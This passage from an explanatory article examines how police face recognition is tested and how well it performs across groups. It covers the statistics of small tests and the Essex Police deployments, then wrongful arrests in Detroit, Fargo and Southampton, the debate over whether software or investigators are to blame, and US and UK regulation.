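| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.8% | 1 in 12,000 |

A lower threshold narrows the gap between Black and white men but produces more false alerts, and Black women get the most. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences in false alerts between groups were statistically significant. The laboratory still considered 45 and 50 equitable with the smaller list, because every group's false alert rate stayed below the national guideline of one per 1,000 people.

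According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who advised against setting the threshold above 55, or below 50 except in unusual cases. A threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more people but increase false alerts by 0.23%, which Taylor thought was not necessarily worth it, and the force stayed at 55. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the watchlist of 180,000. With a list of 2,000, the increase would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 people, so the case against a slightly lower threshold is weaker than it looks from those figures.

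### What a small test can rule out

When a test finds no errors, a simple formula shows how high the true error rate could still be. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a classifier makes no errors on n independent test cases, the upper limit on its error rate p at 95% confidence is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is known as the rule of three.

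For a subgroup of 50 people with no errors, the limit is 3/50, or 6%. To show directly that a group's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 people from that group and no errors. The National Physical Laboratory had 60 Black women. It partly made up for this by using a watchlist about 90 times as large as Essex's, which made false alerts more common and easier to measure. It then scaled the rate down to match the smaller list, which is accurate only if false alerts grow in proportion to the size of the list.

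Filming the same people repeatedly adds less evidence than the number of trials suggests. If 50 people each walk past ten times, there are 500 trials, and the rule would give a limit of 0.6%. But someone who resembles a person on the watchlist on the first walk will still resemble that person on the tenth. At a threshold of 55, all seven false alerts in the laboratory's test came from three people. The published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks, and more walks by her would reveal little about other Black women.

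Let m be the number of walks per person and r the correlation between one person's walks, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always have the same result. The number of independent trials that would provide the same information is roughly:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each person makes ten walks and the correlation between walks by the same person is 0.5, 500 walks are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and the upper limit is 3.3%. If the correlation is 1, they are equivalent to no more than 50. The laboratory did not treat walks as independent. It calculated a rate for each person and then compared people. Its standard error for the share recognised was 0.9 percentage points, compared with the 0.5 expected if all 3,988 walks had been independent, so they were equivalent to only about 1,200 independent walks.

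The Cambridge team had about 12 observations per person. If all the observations were independent, a 10-point gap between Black participants and everyone else would be about four standard errors. If they were as correlated as in the laboratory's test, it would be about two, close to the threshold for statistical significance. Unless the analysis accounted for repeated walks by the same person, the gap is therefore less certain than it would seem from the number of observations.

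Four of the six false alerts in the Cambridge test involved Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If the six alerts were independent, four or more would involve Black people by chance about 3% of the time. If one person accounted for several of them, the evidence of a disparity would be much weaker. The study called the imbalance "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Jennings summarises the result as no disparity in incorrect identification, which goes further than the study did.

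### Four false alerts on the street

In its first 76 deployments, Essex Police recorded four false alerts. Jennings describes the watchlist picture behind each one:

- In October 2024, someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph.
- On 18 August 2025, the picture was a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected.
- On 23 August, the picture was of reasonable quality, and the score of 55.19 was barely above the threshold.
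- On 26 August, a large file showed a missing child from the side. The score was 75.46.

On its web page, the force blames poor-quality images for all four. That explanation fits the first two well, but the third could be a lookalike whose score was near the threshold. The fourth image had plenty of detail but was taken from an unsuitable angle.

That last alert shows a gap in the laboratory's test. A threshold of 63 would not have stopped an alert at 75, though it would have looked completely safe in the test, where no false alert scored above 61. The test's watchlist contained custody photographs, which normally show the face from the front, while police looking for a missing child have to use whatever picture the family can provide.

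The four false alerts are also hard to turn into a rate because the reported totals of faces seen differ. Jennings reports 2,586,230 faces, or one false alert per 647,000. On its website, Essex Police reports "more than 108,000" for the same 76 deployments, or one per 27,000. The Southend deployment of October 2024 alone scanned 39,401 faces, so the lower total is probably wrong or counts something else. Essex Police also presents "less than 0.2%" and one in 57,000 as the same risk, although the laboratory figures behind them are for watchlists of different sizes, 180,000 and 1,800.

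Deployment records cannot show how many people the system missed, because nobody knows who on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert. Only a test with known participants, like the two in 2025, can measure that.

### The pause and the return

The force paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, the day of the fourth false alert. Jennings links the pause to the run of false alerts, while the force has publicly attributed it to the Cambridge findings. Both may have contributed. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the data protection regulator.

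In November 2025 the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force not to ignore either study, and to talk to both teams together about why their results differed. Corsight told the force it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications, but the force gives no figures. The force now accepts a watchlist picture only if the face is at least 100 pixels wide, and the system tries to match a passing face only once it reaches 60 pixels, up from 50. These changes should prevent errors like the first two, but not the last.

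Essex Police's revised procedure (2026) also requires quarterly reviews of what happens after alerts. The force says its earlier deployments show no disparity between groups in alerts, stops or arrests. But these records include only the people the system flagged, and the force does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists. If the system keeps missing more white people than Black people, a review of alerts may not reveal it.

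Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives Corsight's figures for the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches. If the faces were independent trials and officers noticed every false alert, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 118,000 for the false alert rate. The limit is higher for a smaller group. If one face in 20 belonged to a Black person, the limit for Black people would be about 1 in 5,900.

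Officers can make a mistake even when an alert is correct. For one of the deployments in 2026, the force's website lists no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention". The force does not explain the entry, but officers may have approached the wrong person after the software matched the right one. The London and South Wales police largely ignored such effects in earlier trials, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. A trial that records only the software's alerts can miss errors by the officers who respond to them.

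### Pictures from real use

Testers can match field conditions more closely by collecting the pictures that users actually take. According to Bot Mutiny, British police inspectors found that some officers had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. A test on clean portraits cannot measure how often such searches fail, and Geradts's artificial security camera pictures fill only part of that gap.

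For objects, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) built the VizWiz-Classification test from 8,900 photographs that blind people had taken to find out what was in them. A photographer who cannot see the screen may not notice that a picture is blurred, dark or badly framed. The 100 models they tested, all trained on ImageNet's categories, struggled with pictures that had these problems. Researchers chose ObjectNet's backgrounds and viewpoints in advance, so VizWiz-Classification is a better guide to how a model will perform in an app that describes pictures to blind people, though not necessarily in a car or a security camera.

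### Finding out why a model fails

A low score on bad pictures does not show which fault caused the errors, because a dark picture may also be blurred or contain a small object. To separate such factors, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) created ImageNet-X, a set of labels for ImageNet's validation images. People marked how each picture differed from typical ones of the same object, using 16 factors such as pose, background and lighting. The researchers could then compare a model's error rate on unusual poses, for example, with its overall error rate.

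The pattern of failures was similar across 2,200 models with different network designs and training methods. Digitally altering the training images could improve performance on one factor and worsen it on another, a trade-off that average accuracy would not show. The labels narrow down the possible causes of a failure but cannot prove one. For example, if small objects tend to appear against cluttered backgrounds, a model that does poorly with clutter will also seem to do poorly with small objects. Changing one factor at a time, as Xiao and colleagues did with backgrounds, gives stronger evidence of the cause.

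Average accuracy also hides differences between groups of people, as Gender Shades showed. To find these differences, testers need to know each person's group, and skin tone is difficult to judge from a photograph.

In deep shade with a quarter of the full light, a face that reflects 40% of the light looks as bright as a face that reflects 10% does in full light. An annotator can use the background to help judge the light, but a tight crop removes most of the background, and automatic exposure and colour correction also change the picture.

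Random mistakes in labelling people's skin tone make a real gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose a system errs on 10% of darker-skinned people and 2% of lighter-skinned people, the groups are equally large, and annotators put a fifth of each group in the other one. The measured error rates would be 8.4% and 3.6%, so the rate for darker-skinned people would appear to be 2.3 times as high instead of five times.

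Labelling mistakes that depend on the light can instead create an apparent gap where skin tone has no effect. If annotators label people in shadow as darker-skinned, and shadow itself causes errors, the system will seem to do worse on dark skin. A colour meter like the one Cook and colleagues used avoids both problems, but it works only when the person is present. The National Physical Laboratory instead asked its participants for their ethnicity. That avoids guessing from pictures, but people of one ethnicity can have very different skin tones, so we can't tell from its results how much of a gap comes from the way a camera records dark skin.

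## Wrongful arrests: the fault of the software or of the investigation?

Tests of the software don't cover what the police do with its results. In the known wrongful arrests that followed a face search, the software returned an innocent person as a possible match and officers acted on it. Better algorithms should prevent such arrests if the software is mostly at fault, but if the officers are, the remedy is better investigation or an end to searches whose results they don't check.

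### How a false match becomes an arrest

The search usually starts with a still from a security camera, which may be dim, grainy or taken from above. An officer or analyst uses software to compare it with a large collection of arrest or driving licence photographs. In Britain, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the software lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies any match before passing it to investigators. Unless a match requires a minimum similarity score, the software always ranks somebody first, even if the culprit is not in the database. In a large database, that person may look very like the culprit.

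Investigators often then show a witness the candidate's photograph in a line-up with several others. The software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit, and the witness is looking for the same resemblance, so the line-up is not an independent check.

A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence when the suspect came from a face search, as some invented figures show. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect whom the police found by other means 5% of the time. An identification is then 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 92%. Now suppose the innocent suspect is a lookalike from a face search, whom the witness picks 40% of the time. The identification is then only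 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the probability of guilt from 50% to just 60%.

A judge deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant may assume a number closer to the first figure. The judge can't correct for the resemblance if the application leaves out how the police found the suspect. The application may also omit the quality of the picture or an alibi.

### Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020

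The first such case to become widely known, through The New York Times in June 2020, began in October 2018, when a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A loss-prevention contractor for the company watched the security video and gave the police a copy. In March 2019, an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a badly lit still from the video, showing a man in a baseball cap, to search a state database of about 49 million photographs.

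An expired licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb, ranked ninth in the results. The examiner sent the photograph to the Detroit police in a report marked, in capital letters, as not a positive identification. According to the report, it was only a lead and did not give probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

The police had nothing else that linked Williams to the theft. They showed the contractor a line-up of six that included the photograph, and she picked Williams. But she had not been in the shop at the time and had seen the thief only on the video. Her choice added almost no evidence beyond the software's match, because both depended on the same footage. According to Williams's later lawsuit, the warrant application did not make this clear.

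In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the thief's picture next to his face to show the difference, and a detective said that the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later. Nobody had checked for an alibi before the arrest, but Williams and his wife later found a video that he had posted online around the time of the theft, while driving home from work.

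A more accurate algorithm, or a rule against searching with such a poor picture, might have kept Williams off the list. The examiner also passed over eight photographs that the software had ranked higher, so human judgement of resemblance contributed to the error. Even then, a routine check of where Williams had been that day could have prevented the arrest.

### Arrests since then

In September 2019, after the search for the watch thief but before Williams's arrest, Detroit adopted a policy of treating a match only as a lead. Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). The software had suggested an old arrest photograph of her, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. Woodruff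 pointed out in her lawsuit that the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but a judge dismissed the lawsuit.

Angela Lipps spent far longer in jail. Between April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Charging documents show that Fargo police used face recognition to identify Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as the woman in the security videos (FOX 9, *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*). She told reporters that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting four children (WITN, *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime*, 2026).

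Lipps spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota at the end of October. Her North Dakota lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was buying things in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (Gall, 2026). The authorities released her in December. The investigators were working on a bank fraud, so they could presumably have obtained the same records before asking for a warrant.

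In March 2026 the Fargo police admitted errors in the investigation but would not apologise (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, 2026). Gall writes that the case had led to a civil lawsuit, but O'Neal describes it as planned in *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*.

In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. The man they arrested told them he had been more than 300 miles away. *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from CBS News, reports that their main evidence against this alibi was a face recognition match. He was later cleared and joined a lawsuit that the ACLU filed in June 2026. CBS News calls him Richard Dillon and dates the arrest to 2023, while the ACLU's list has a Robert Dillion, arrested in August 2024. By October,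 *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) had described several wrongful arrests in which the police treated candidate matches as probable cause.

A match alone cannot refute an alibi, though those officers seem to have thought it could. A search of millions of faces can return a lookalike, so an alibi that places the suspect 300 miles from the crime is a good reason to think the software may have found the wrong person.

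### How many cases there are

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports "more than a dozen" known wrongful arrests in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure of at least nine as of March 2026. The two organisations may disagree about which cases are well enough documented.

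INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, reports in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* that most of the people on the ACLU's April 2026 list are Black, but gives no exact number. It also says that police put at least seven of the people on the list in photo line-ups because the software had flagged them. The more recent cases include white people, such as Lipps.

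The true number of wrongful arrests could be much higher. A case usually enters the list only if a lawyer or journalist learns that the police used face recognition, and the police do not always tell the person they arrest. Some people go home after a night in custody and never sue. Others may plead guilty to avoid a trial, even if they are innocent, and nobody then looks for an error. No national register records the searches, so the list cannot be used to calculate a rate of wrongful arrests per search.

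The share of Black people on the list doesn't by itself show that the software was to blame. Three of the known cases come from Detroit, where more than three-quarters of the residents are Black. If the police there mostly searched for Black suspects, even an algorithm with equal error rates for every group would produce most of its false candidates in those searches.

### Who is to blame?

Police forces and vendors say that a match is a lead that officers are responsible for checking. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, calls excessive trust in matches a fixable "training and habit problem". The headline of Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* cites both the software's error and the investigation. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of the Williams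 case, said that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. He meant this as an argument for human checks, but it is also a reason to ask why a detective would build a case on one match.

A good deal of evidence supports the defence. Basic enquiries would probably have cleared Williams and Lipps, and the report police received on Williams included a warning about what a match could not prove.

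Critics answer that a system includes the ways people predictably misuse it. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Matthew Guariglia (2025) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites a Washington Post investigation into how officers use the results. He says that in practice they "routinely ignore protocol" and immediately arrest the person the software ranks as the most likely match. The US crash investigators took a similar view of Tesla's Autopilot when they criticised both an inattentive driver and the design that made over-reliance possible.

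Both sides can be right about the cause of a particular arrest. The false match led police to suspect Williams, and a proper check would have prevented his arrest. The two sides disagree over which failure is easier to prevent. Woodruff's arrest, more than three years after Detroit adopted its lead-only policy, suggests that telling officers to be careful isn't enough. Her arrest is weaker evidence against stricter rules that forbid particular steps, because those rules are newer and less common.

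Some critics would object even to software that made no errors. Guariglia wants a ban on police use "whether it is fully accurate or not". An accurate system can track people to a protest, a clinic or a place of worship more reliably than an inaccurate one, and equal error rates across groups would not prevent that. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, raises concerns about privacy, free expression and assembly for similar reasons, although it also recognises the technology's potential value to victims of crime.

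Supporters of live face recognition point to the offenders it finds. The Home Office credits fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. It also reports a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the previous year, but without figures for a similar area that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. A complete ban would give up the benefit of these arrests. Whether that benefit justifies the loss of privacy is partly a question of values, which can't be answered by measuring error rates.

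### Do human checks work in Britain?

When the UK government published the tests of the Cognitec software in December 2025, its *Summary* said the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the software's bias. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used retrospective searches.

The association of elected police commissioners (APCC, 2025) said that the lack of known harm to individuals was "more by luck than design".

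In January 2026 officers handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton over a burglary about 100 miles away, and held him for almost 10 hours. According to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, his lawyer, Gould (2026), argues that the reviewing officers saw only broad racial similarities and ignored clear differences between the faces. Gould is arguing a client's case, but the operator and the investigator should each have had a chance to notice the error.

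CaraComp's summary of the inspectorate's November 2026 report gives 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026. About 216,000 of them (74%) returned at least one possible match, but the figures do not show how many found the right person. The inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks. They also found that the software was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, that the police did not always record their searches, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

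These findings contradict the earlier confidence in procedures, at least for some investigations, but "some cases" could mean a handful or thousands. The missing records make it harder to find out how many, and may leave the police unable to explain later why somebody became a suspect. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary how the government tracked arrests that followed a wrong identification, and how many there had been.

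### Separating the software's errors from unequal policing

Three quantities determine how many people in a group the police wrongly arrest after a search:

wrongful arrests = searches × share of searches that produce a false candidate × share of those candidates whom the police arrest

Suppose a police force makes 2,000 searches for Black suspects and 1,000 for white suspects. The software produces a false candidate in 2% of the searches for Black suspects and 1% of those for white suspects, and the police arrest one in 20 of these candidates. On average, they wrongly arrest four Black people for every white person. If a better algorithm lowered the error rate for Black suspects to 1%, the ratio would still be two to one, because the police searched for Black suspects twice as often.

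The number of searches depends on the police, and the share of false candidates depends on both the police and the software. Groups that the police arrest more often have more possible lookalikes in a database of arrest photographs. According to Gould, Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because of a previous wrongful arrest. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, by Wilding and Milmo, describes a national collection of more than 16 million images that includes many people who were never charged. Michigan's driving licence photographs are different because they cover most adults, whether or not they have had contact with the police.

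Police forces could measure the three quantities separately if they kept the right records. For each search they would need to log the probe image, the settings, the candidates and what the investigation eventually established. Researchers could then:

- run the same probe images through several algorithms on the same database, so that any difference in the results comes from the software
- repeat the searches on a database with equal numbers from each group, to see how much of the gap came from its make-up
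- show reviewers false candidates from different groups, without the scores, and count how many they wrongly accept.

The last test matters because people also tend to find faces of other races harder to tell apart, so a reviewer may be least able to catch the errors the software makes most often. The National Physical Laboratory has done part of this work by combining Cognitec's error rates with arrest figures, but no comparable study has traced errors in real searches through to arrests.

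The ACLU's list is weak evidence that policing has a large influence on who is wrongfully arrested, though it doesn't show that the software's bias has none. According to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited by CaraComp, the leading system in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. If the software's errors alone determined who was arrested, older Black women should be prominent among the cases. Most of the known cases instead involve men below retirement age, the people the police search for most.

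### Rules for police and shops

The ACLU sued the Detroit police on Williams's behalf in 2021, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and binding rules. The police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. Before putting a candidate in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department had to review every case since 2017 in which it had used a match to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

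The line-up rule would have stopped the case against Williams, because the police had no other evidence at that point. It also directly addresses the problem of convincing lookalikes, which a warning that a match is "only a lead" does not. But the rule applies to only one police department, and its strength depends on what officers and judges accept as independent evidence, which should take more than living in the same city as the culprit.

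Shops can also act on a false match, often with fewer checks than the police. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities, and a lack of proper safeguards before the system went into use. The FTC also alleged that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy and used poor-quality images. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it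 had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

The order treated the software, the pictures and the staff's conduct as one system for which the company was responsible. A police department that buys an algorithm, chooses the threshold and trains its officers could reasonably bear the same responsibility.

On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced plans for a new law under which an independent regulator would monitor police use of face recognition and similar technologies. If a force refused to comply, the regulator could ask a court for an injunction to stop it using them. The software would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The government also promised a legal code of practice for the police and a separate one for businesses, including shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends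 the planned framework to other public bodies.

Compulsory testing would make it harder for a police force to adopt software without knowing its error rates, as Essex did when it relied on tests of other algorithms. Testing alone would not have prevented Choudhury's arrest, because the government already had test results that showed the bias. The regulator's power to monitor forces may matter more, if the regulator uses it to examine what investigators do after a match.

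William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans, but in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code, how the government will enforce the rules for businesses, and whether the regulator will have enough money and expertise. The human rights committee earlier asked whether the police would have to use the new Idemia algorithm at settings where tests had found no significant bias. The November announcement promises tests but does not mention limits on the settings.
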